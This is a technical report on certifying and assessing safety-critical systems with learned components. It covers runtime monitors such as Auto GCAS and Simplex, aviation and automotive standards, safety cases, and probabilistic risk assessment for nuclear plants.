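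Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026, and that Israel will install it on its own F-16s. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths.

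This is strong evidence that the pattern works, but it doesn't supply a catch rate for a fault tree, because a count of saves leaves out the occasions when the system should have acted and did not. The system also supervises human pilots, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that it contains no machine learning. The same paper considers runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks themselves.

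Auto GCAS takes control completely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler system, Guardrails, tested on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre. The backup's share of control, λ, ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 tests over five flights, Guardrails kept the aircraft within its limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them.

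By the failure-free rule, 14 successes alone could not exclude a failure rate of about one in five. The mathematical guarantee behind the method is better evidence, if the model of the aircraft is accurate. These flights also had a human pilot as the main controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related method to a simulated VISTA that was flown by a neural network and heading towards another aircraft.

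### False alarms and missing fallbacks

A monitor that intervenes unnecessarily reduces availability, the share of time that the function is in use, and can also reduce safety. Suppose a monitor checks a component ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. That is 0.036 false alarms an hour, or one every 28 hours. If the component makes a real error only once in 1,000 hours, the monitor will raise 36 false alarms for each real error.

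Each false alarm switches control to the backup. If the backup fails once in 1,000 uses, false alarms add 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ hazardous failures per hour, more than three times the 10⁻⁵ missed by a monitor that catches 99 per cent of errors. The analyst should therefore include "false alarm and backup fails" as a separate branch of the fault tree. Adjusting the monitor to raise fewer alarms usually makes it catch fewer errors.

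Frequent false alarms also encourage people to switch the monitor off. Air Combat Command, which oversees US Air Force fighters, has a rule that Auto GCAS should activate only when needed to prevent a collision, so the system waits until the last moment and the pilot can override it. Waiting is easier to design into a monitor that can calculate the last safe moment than into one that checks whether an image looks unusual.

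Runtime assurance also requires a safe state to fall back to. A car can usually stop, a helicopter can land or hover, and an aeroplane can circle, but these states are safe only in some circumstances. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than before, and an aeroplane can circle only while it has fuel. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was performing a manoeuvre its designers intended as a safe response to a collision.

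Some functions have no safe fallback at the moment they are needed. In the runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied, losing the steering is as catastrophic as steering the wrong way. A monitor that only disconnects a faulty network would replace one catastrophic failure condition with another. The designer needs a second means of steering that works immediately, and if a conventional system can do that well enough, the network may not be worth using. Handing control to a person, as in some weapon systems, works only if that person is ready and has time to act.

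### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor usually cannot check a perception network's answer directly, so many designs check whether the network's input resembles its training data. SafeML is a family of statistical methods for doing this. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies SafeML to a network that reads speed limit signs for a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles following a leader.

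When the network classifies an image as a 60 km/h sign, SafeML compares the image's pixel values with those of the training images of 60 km/h signs. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the smallest average change needed to make one set of values match the other. It then draws random samples from the training data and finds what share of them are at least as far away as the new image. SafeML marks the image as unfamiliar if this share, the p-value, is below 0.01, as it would be if only four samples in 1,000 were that far away.

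In one test, the network misread a dark, partly hidden 70 km/h sign as 60, and SafeML correctly marked the image as unfamiliar. A Bayesian network then combined this result with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors to give a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". When the image was marked as unfamiliar and the vehicle was below the speed on the sign, critical failure was the most likely state, at 54 per cent, and the vehicle would fall back to a simpler form of cruise control. Without SafeML, the probability of critical failure was 4 per cent and that of "fully safe" was 42 per cent, even when the network had misread the sign.

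These results show that a warning can change the system's behaviour, but not how often the warning is right. The detailed results cover only ten cases, and in two of them SafeML raised an alarm although the network had read the sign correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues also report that SafeML occasionally misses errors. They chose mainly images that the network had misclassified, so the results cannot provide a catch rate or a false alarm rate for a fault tree. The 54 per cent is also less informative than it looks. Six of the eight marked cases had exactly this probability, because SafeML gives the Bayesian network only a yes or no, not a measure of how unfamiliar the image is.

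More fundamentally, detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting errors, since the network may read a dark sign correctly and misread a bright one. An image of a wheelchair user at midday has ordinary colours and brightness, so a test of pixel values would probably not flag it. Other detectors look for subtler differences, but Fenn and colleagues note that many of these are learned. A learned detector needs the same kind of evidence as the network it checks.

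### Updating the fault tree in use

An ordinary fault tree gives an average over all the conditions a vehicle is expected to meet. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in dry weather and one in 100 in heavy rain, and 5 per cent of encounters happen in heavy rain. The average miss rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 × 10⁻⁴. Once heavy rain begins, the miss rate is 10⁻², about 17 times the average, and a car that could use this figure would slow down.

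*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) converts a fault tree into a Bayesian network, as Dai does, but runs the network while the vehicle is moving. A table of conditional probabilities replaces each gate, and extra nodes represent rain, fog, light and speed. The network recalculates the confidence placed in the object detector whenever the sensors detect a change in conditions.

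The demonstration is a proof of concept for automated valet parking. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which tests or simulations can later refine, so an early confidence score may be little more than expert opinion. The method also uses simulation results to adjust the limits of the operating domain automatically. Engineers should check these limits, because in the published example one rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h in certain light and fog, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same conditions if rainfall is low.

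A Bayesian network can respond only to conditions that have a node and a working sensor. If its score decides when the car brakes, it also acts as a monitor, and developers must verify its tables, software and sensors to the monitor's assurance level.

### Using learned outputs in the safety layer

Some recent designs give the monitor an easier question than the network's. Perception Simplex, a form of runtime assurance for driverless cars, uses a conventional algorithm that looks for solid objects in LiDAR data, without trying to identify them. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses. The algorithm is certain to detect an object at distance x if its height y satisfies

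y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. This formula gives the distance at which detection is certain, and so the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car.

The safety layer does not know where the lanes are, so it also brakes for objects beside the car's path. The learned system can detect lanes, but standards for safety-critical software do not let a safety layer rely on such unverified information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) shows when an exception would be justified.

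They represent the driving system as a graph in which each function is a node and each arrow carries information from one function to another. A fault can travel along an arrow with some probability. Suppose a lane detection fault reaches the planner with probability f₁, an obstacle detection fault reaches it with probability f₂, and a lane detection fault corrupts the safety layer with probability f₃. If both detectors are faulty, the probability that the planner also fails is

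f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the designs compare as follows.

| Faulty function | Learned system alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

Using the lane information weakens the protection against obstacle detection faults only when both detectors are faulty. If the safety layer instead used a function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as image preparation, one fault there could disable both the detector and its check, so Bansal and colleagues prohibit this. They also exclude functions that come after the obstacle detector, because using these would create loops that their analysis does not cover.

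The design was tested in a driving simulator where the learned system was made to miss a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each arrangement. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system alone hit it every time, and both Simplex designs always stopped. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the car did not need to stop, but Perception Simplex completed only one of its ten runs. Synergistic Simplex completed seven, because it often eased off the accelerator instead of braking. In a separate simulation, the safety layer sent information about the missed obstacle to the planner so that it could choose another path, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

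The guarantee assumes that sensors work and that obstacles do not move towards the car or across its path, so it excludes pedestrians crossing the road. Its definition of independence requires only that neither function feeds the other. This is weaker than the independence an AND gate requires, because both functions may depend on the same input. In the simulated car, one learned model detects lanes and obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data, so glare or fog could make both detections fail at once. The table gives the risk once both have failed, but not how often that happens. An analyst would have to add the shared causes to the fault tree and estimate their probabilities before claiming that the design meets a failure budget.

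## Showing compliance in aviation and road vehicles

After analysing a design, developers have to convince whoever approves it that it is safe. Aviation has a settled way of doing this for conventional systems, and regulators are now deciding how much of it to keep for learned components. Road vehicles have several newer standards, most of them voluntary.

### Three aviation standards

Aircraft developers use three industry documents together. ARP4754B describes how to develop an aircraft and its systems, ARP4761A how to assess their safety, and DO-178C how to develop their software. For the taxiing alert in Pai's example, the work would go in this order:

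1. Using the methods in ARP4761A, engineers assess the hazards and grade a malfunction of the alert as minor.
2. They draw a fault tree for the proposed design and divide the failure budget among its parts. Following ARP4754B, they also give each function, and each piece of hardware or software, a development assurance level, in this case D.
3. Programmers write the software to level D under DO-178C.
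4. The engineers put the final hardware failure rates into the tree, confirm that the system meets its budget, and check that the programmers met every objective for level D.

DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Some of them assume that a person wrote the program's logic. One of these is traceability, which means linking each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code to a requirement. Code with no requirement may do something nobody intended. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers cannot trace a network's weights (the parameters that multiply its inputs) in this way. Even in a small network, such as the runway alignment example used by Paul and colleagues, which has about 2,300 parameters, nobody can name the requirement that any one parameter implements.

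Structural coverage also loses its meaning for neural networks. Testers record which parts of the code their tests run, because untested code points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a part that should not be there. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input, so Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. A sign detector could reach that figure on one photograph of an empty taxiway, without being tested on a single sign.

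These problems are less serious at level D, because DO-178C requires structural coverage and checks of source code against the detailed design only at level C and above. A network at level D can therefore fit the existing rules with few changes.

DO-178C still applies to the code that runs the network. Developers usually train the network on powerful computers and then convert it for a smaller processor, so they also have to check that it produces the same outputs on the aircraft as it did after training.

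### EASA's route from hazard to test score

EASA published its expectations in Concept Paper Issue 2 in March 2024. The paper is guidance, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a formal document agreed with the applicant. The paper begins by classifying systems by how much authority the user keeps.

| Level | What the system does | Person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | An alert that a No Entry sign is ahead |
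| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically while a person monitors it and can override it | Full | Braking at the sign unless the pilot intervenes |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with a person | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Acts by itself, and a person can intervene when alerted | Limited | A fleet of drones with one supervisor |
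| 3B | Acts with nobody supervising | None | Runway alignment without a pilot |

Issue 2 covers levels 1 and 2. These levels are separate from severity, and EASA uses both level and severity to decide which of its objectives an applicant must meet.

EASA relies on what it calls learning assurance instead of traceability and coverage. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs well enough on new inputs. They define the operating domain, check that the data represent it, and record how each version of the model came from its data. They then test the trained model and, separately, the version that will run on the aircraft.

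Issue 2 also gives a procedure for turning test scores into probabilities for a safety assessment. Applied to the sign detector, it would go roughly as follows. The engineers list the failure modes, such as a missed sign, and choose a measure for each. Suppose the network misses the sign in 6 per cent of training images, and the engineers estimate that it will do up to 4 percentage points worse on new ones. This difference is the generalisation gap:

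error on new inputs ≤ error on training data + generalisation gap = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10

Next, they account for the processing that follows the network. If errors on the 12 images are independent, a miss rate of 0.10 per image gives a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of missing the sign under Pai's counting rule. Finally, they look for parts of the operating domain where errors are unusually common, such as taxiways with faded signs, and add protection or restrict the system's use there.

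EASA wants the resulting probability to be conservative and warns that these errors are averages. If the gap is too wide, the applicant can constrain the training further or change the system's design. The mathematical bounds for deep networks are usually far too wide, so most applicants would have to estimate the gap from separate test data, which EASA also allows. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways of meeting the learning assurance objectives, and has published the final report.

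This procedure is close to Pai's, but it can be used only for less severe hazards. EASA will initially reject any learned component that contains a level A or B item, because operators have little experience with the guidance and some of the hardest objectives have no accepted means of compliance.

The paper also forbids applicants to reduce the assurance level of items within a learned component. It is less clear whether they may still pair a level C network with a level A monitor outside the component, as in the designs Fenn and colleagues describe. Issue 2 lets the safety analysis assign different levels to different learned components in one system. But Bezzecchi and colleagues understand EASA to allow no reduction merely because a component is part of a larger system. An applicant would be wise to settle this with EASA before building the monitor.

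### European rules in progress

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, intended first for the areas of aviation that the Act identifies and possibly for others later. The proposal covers data-driven systems and includes guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

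The specifications are general and do not yet amend the rules for particular kinds of aircraft or operation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and excludes safety-related systems that continue to learn in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter approach and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their processing. Taken literally, that position would exclude most neural networks, however well they performed in tests.

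EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general specifications to existing aviation rules, but did not include one when it listed its recent AI work for a conference of aviation authorities that September (EASA, 2026). The same month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains. Until EASA adopts those requirements, applicants have to negotiate project by project.

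In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the guidance for comment. It would extend the guidance to level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules or knowledge).

### The joint industry standard

Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working on the machine learning counterpart to DO-178C, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that closed in April 2025 and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on use cases, are due in June 2027.

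The draft standard covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. Applicants must still assess the system's hazards. They cannot use it for a component that needs a level stricter than C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

The presentation gives no failure rate that a model must meet. It describes a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", and treats only the supporting hardware as subject to random failure. It also describes safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. These positions are compatible only if the requirements state how much error is acceptable. A sign detector that misses 10 per cent of images is "correct" if its requirement allows that rate. Someone still has to derive the allowed rate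 from the system's failure budget, as Pai does.

Even level C, the strictest level the draft allows, would be hard to meet, because showing by testing that a component meets the budget for major failure conditions takes 300,000 hours without a failure.

### The FAA and Overarching Properties

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours starting with static models in low-risk functions and using existing methods wherever they work. When a project raises an issue that the rules do not cover, the FAA and the applicant agree on an approach in an "issue paper".

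Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also has doubts about the draft of ED-324, which it thinks focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA would rather see requirements for measurable characteristics, such as the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how fully the data cover the valid inputs. These are closer to what a fault tree needs, because even a flawless development record does not establish the model's miss rate. If the two regulators do not agree on requirements, manufacturers may have to certify the same component twice, which Bezzecchi and colleagues fear would make some projects uneconomic.

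The FAA also sponsors research, which does not represent its policy. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. The GE study of runway alignment by Paul and colleagues attempts a more specific answer for a level A function. It replaces the detailed objectives of DO-178C with an argument that the component has three "Overarching Properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative for software that existing standards do not suit:

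- **Intent:** the stated requirements correctly and completely capture what the system's users and owners want.
- **Correctness:** the component meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the component that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Each property depends on premises that the applicant must support with evidence. For example, the safety assessment leads to a requirement that the training data include every known variation in the images that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks. The argument covers only the learned component, and the other hardware and software can follow the usual standards.

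Innocuity is the hardest property to show. In conventional code, reviewers can look for parts that no requirement explains, but a network has no such identifiable parts. Paul and colleagues instead ask the applicant to list every way the component could contribute to a hazard, and to show that a requirement on the component, or on the system that receives its output, deals with each one. If the list is complete and the requirements are met, any remaining behaviour should be harmless. But they acknowledge that it is hard to prove the list complete, as it is for any hazard list.

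The requirement on the receiving system also has two weaknesses. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If darkness makes all three wrong in the same way, they will agree and the system will announce nothing. If they disagree, an announcement is useful only if someone can take over the steering, which nobody can do in the version without a pilot. Paul and colleagues offer this design only as a simple illustration.

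The evidence for the example network falls far short of what level A requires. Its images came from a flight simulator and show one runway from a camera on the right wing. The test set has 26,396 images. Even if these were independent and the network had made no unsafe errors on them, the failure-free rule would support a claimed probability of unsafe error of about 10⁻⁴ per image at best. Paul and colleagues leave open how to quantify a model's failure probability as engineers do for a conventional sensor. The study therefore provides a structure for a level A argument but does not show that anyone could complete one.

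### Standards for road vehicles and industry

Carmakers have to combine more standards than aircraft makers do. ISO 26262 grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest, the reverse of the order in aviation. The grade depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and whether the driver could prevent it.

| Standard | What developers must do about a learned component | Numerical limits |
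|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control hardware faults and mistakes in the surrounding code; it has no specific method for trained models | For ASIL D, 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour; none for software |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Derive safety requirements for the model from those of the vehicle, show that the data are suitable, analyse the model's possible errors, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable | None that applies to every model |
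| UL 4600 | Write a safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision, covering matters such as data collection and labelling, and have it independently assessed | None; developers set and justify their own |
| IEC 61508 | Follow the general process for safety-related electronics and software in industry | For the strictest grade in continuous use, 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour |
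| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Decide whether existing safety standards suit the technology, and if not, whether other methods can show that it is safe | None |

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on both and extends the analysis to the data and the training. For the braking car, a labelling instruction that left out wheelchair users would be a defect in the dataset, and the developer would have to look for it.

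ISO 26262 developed from a general standard, IEC 61508. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 says little about AI, except that it recommends against using it to correct faults in any safety function above the lowest grade. ISO/IEC TR 5469 supplements IEC 61508 and sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for class I. They are not sufficient for class II, but developers can find other methods to show that the technology has the necessary properties. No known methods are adequate for class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read might belong in class I, while a deep network would probably be in class II or III. The report gives only guidance, and ISO and IEC planned a further document, TS 22440, to set requirements.

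These standards have limited legal force. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which do not require them to follow ISO 26262 or UL 4600. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires approval before sale and gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an example acceptance criterion. That figure applies to the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer would have to divide it among the vehicle's hazards before setting a target for a pedestrian detector.

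### Safety cases and AMLAS

Several of these approaches require a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case connects the analyses in the previous sections, each of which supports only part of the conclusion. A shortened one for the taxiing alert might look like this:

```
The alert is safe enough for taxiing at the listed airports
├── The hazard list is complete enough
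│       Evidence: two teams' lists, log of new hazard types
├── A malfunction is within the budget of 10⁻³ per flight hour
│   ├── The fault tree is correct
│   │       Evidence: independent review, search for shared causes
│   ├── The hardware meets its failure rates
│   │       Evidence: service records
│   └── The learned component misses at most 2 in 10,000 signs
│           Evidence: 15,000 encounters without a miss
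└── The alert is used only in its operating domain
        Evidence: list of airports, tests of the input monitor
```

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for writing the part of a safety case that covers the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages, each with a template for the argument and a list of the evidence the argument needs.

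1. **Scope:** the developers take the safety requirements for the component from the system's hazard analysis.
2. **Requirements:** they translate these into performance and robustness requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. **Data:** they show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning:** they justify the choice of model and the way they trained it.
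5. **Verification:** they test the model on data that its developers did not use.
6. **Deployment:** they show that the model still meets its requirements inside the complete system.

The safety case for the SMIRK pedestrian braking system follows these stages. AMLAS makes gaps easier to see, because a reviewer can ask for the evidence for each claim. It does not set a miss rate or make one easier to demonstrate. If the hazard analysis supplies the wrong requirement at the first stage, the developers can complete the other five stages correctly and still build an unsafe component.

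In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, Leveson raised the more general objection that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, whereas hazard analysis requires them to look for ways it could cause harm.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. It was already in place when Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards.

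Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but shortened and renamed "risk cases". Defenders reply that a biased team can also produce a poor fault tree or fill in a checklist carelessly, and that a written argument at least lets others examine the reasoning. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed that developers also record "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false, and answer each one. In the example above, a defeater for the claim about missed signs would be that all 15,000 encounters took place in summer. Paul and colleagues cite work by Späth and others that applied defeaters to Overarching Properties arguments for three machine learning systems.

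This is a reasonable answer to Leveson, provided that someone other than the developers looks for the defeaters. There is little experimental evidence on whether safety cases produce safer systems than other forms of certification do. For learned components, an applicant also has more opportunities to choose favourable evidence, because the same team often selects the test data, the performance measure and the threshold.

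### What regulators have approved

The best-documented approval in aviation is of a method for showing compliance. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. The pilot makes the decision, and the function is level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how Collins can show that the network complies with several equipment standards. They do not report that the FAA has approved a product containing the network. Compliance is also easier to show for this function than for recognising signs in photographs, because the conventional algorithm can presumably supply the correct answer for any test input, whereas no such algorithm exists for sign recognition.

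Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the likely candidates were systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. In an interview with Vertical about a camera-based detection system, Bas Gouverneur also hoped to certify the first avionics with machine learning by the end of 2025. However, the list of recent AI work that EASA presented in September 2026 contains guidance, research and proposed rules but no approved product.

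Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at automation level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects the first at level 3B in 2050. Neither EASA's guidance nor the draft industry standard yet offers a way to certify a learned component whose failure would fall into either of the two most severe classes.

Road authorities have allowed much more than aviation authorities have. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, including some in California, where they operate under state permits. In December 2021, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives on motorways in traffic at up to 60 km/h while the driver does something else. The UN regulation used for that approval sets requirements for the complete driving system, including tests and an audit of the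 manufacturer's safety analysis, but it doesn't set a failure rate for individual neural networks.

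## Doing the analysis in a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators want to know whether each safety system is good enough and how often the whole plant is likely to have a serious accident. Analysts estimate that frequency using probabilistic risk assessment, which links the fault trees for the plant's safety systems into one model.

### From fault trees to core damage

The model starts with an initiating event, such as a pump failure that cuts off the normal cooling water. An event tree then branches forward from that event, depending on whether each safety system works. The example below uses invented numbers.

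```
Loss of normal cooling water (0.1 per year)
├── Reactor shuts down
│   ├── Backup cooling works                     no core damage
│   └── Backup cooling fails (10⁻⁴)
│       ├── Operators restore cooling            no core damage
│       └── Operators do not restore it (10⁻¹)   core damage, 10⁻⁶ per year
└── Reactor does not shut down (10⁻⁵)
    ├── Emergency boron injection works          no core damage
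    └── Boron injection fails (10⁻¹)             core damage, 10⁻⁷ per year
```

Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Multiplying along the first damaging sequence gives 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶ per year, and the two damaging sequences add up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per year. A full assessment repeats this calculation for leaks, fires, earthquakes and other initiating events. It can also continue from core damage to radioactive releases and health effects.

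Analysts use a fault tree to calculate the probability that a system such as backup cooling fails, with that failure as the tree's top event. One electrical supply may feed several systems, so analysts merge the fault trees along each sequence and look for cut sets that make more than one system fail.

A learned component could affect the result at several points. A learned controller for the cooling pumps could make the initiating event more frequent. If a neural network decided when to shut the reactor down, its errors would be basic events under "reactor does not shut down". Learned software that advises the operators could change how often they fail to restore cooling.

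### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The first full assessment of this kind was the NRC's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. It estimated the probability of a complete core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, the 94 reactors now operating in the United States would have one meltdown about every 210 years.

The study gave ranges as well as single figures. *WASH-1400: Quantifying the Uncertainties* (Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche, 1981) reports that the study's estimates of early deaths were uncertain by a factor of four either way in the number of deaths and a factor of five either way in the probability. An accident rated at one in a million per year might therefore have a true annual probability between one in 5 million and one in 200,000.

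The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the group commended the method and had no reason to think the risk estimate itself was too high or too low. According to an NRC statement, the group also found that the executive summary lent itself to misuse and that the study team had sometimes evaded cogent criticism. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

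The Electric Power Research Institute disagreed about the numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study could have been too optimistic, but by less than a factor of four, and that it was more likely too pessimistic. The institute belongs to the industry, so it was not neutral.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater and shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, which let coolant escape. The operators took a high water level in one vessel to mean that the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

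The accident supported the study's finding that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. But the study had analysed two plants of other designs. Analysts at the time also mostly modelled operators failing to act, and paid less attention to operators turning down a working system. In 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling before they found the leak.

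The accident cast more doubt on the study's overall estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. US commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied only about a 2 per cent chance of a meltdown. Either the estimated rate was too low for plants like Three Mile Island or the industry was unlucky, and a single partial meltdown is not enough evidence to tell which.

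### Giving conventional software a probability

Most American reactors started with analogue control and protection systems, which their owners have been slowly replacing with digital ones. Leaving software faults out of a risk model means assuming the new software never fails, so analysts have looked for a failure probability to include.

*An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt at Idaho National Laboratory to analyze a digital reactor trip system, which shuts a reactor down by dropping control rods into the core. Its four divisions do the same job, so the failure of one does not disable the system.

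They found the software failures with a method that combines STPA with a fault tree, from *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2020). The analysts first draw the tree for the hardware. They use STPA to list unsafe control actions, such as a processor failing to send a needed trip signal, and add the relevant ones to the tree as basic events. An ordinary STPA diagram can hide duplicated parts, so they draw the control structure in layers that show each division and processor. They also add a basic event for each group of identical processors failing together. They then check the cut sets for any single failure that could disable the system. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) extends this approach to the displays that operators use.

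To calculate the probabilities, Zhang and colleagues assume that software failures result from human errors during development. They estimate how likely these errors are with techniques designed for mistakes by plant staff, and combine the causes in a Bayesian network. The software figures below are for the processors that compare sensor readings with the trip limits.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
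| One processor's software fails alone | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Software fails in all the processors of one division | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Software fails in all four divisions | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The digital trip system fails | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The older analogue trip system fails | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

With the digital system, the calculated frequency of core damage after ordinary disturbances fell by 40 per cent, from 1.07 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. All of the reduction came from sequences in which the reactor fails to shut down. However, the analogue system had only two divisions, so the digital system's extra redundancy may account for much of the improvement.

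The probability that all four divisions fail together is the least certain figure. The beta-factor method puts it at about 4.5 per cent of a processor's total failure probability. But if the divisions run the same program on nearly the same readings, a software fault that causes one to fail will probably cause them all to fail. Treating every software failure as shared would raise the figure to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

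The effect on the trip system depends on what else can shut the reactor down. Even the original figure is nearly seven times the failure probability of the whole system, so the tree must include another route to shutdown that the software fault does not block. If that route fails once in 100 attempts, treating all software failures as shared would raise the system's failure probability from 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ to about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. The digital system would still appear more reliable than the analogue one, but mainly because of the other route.

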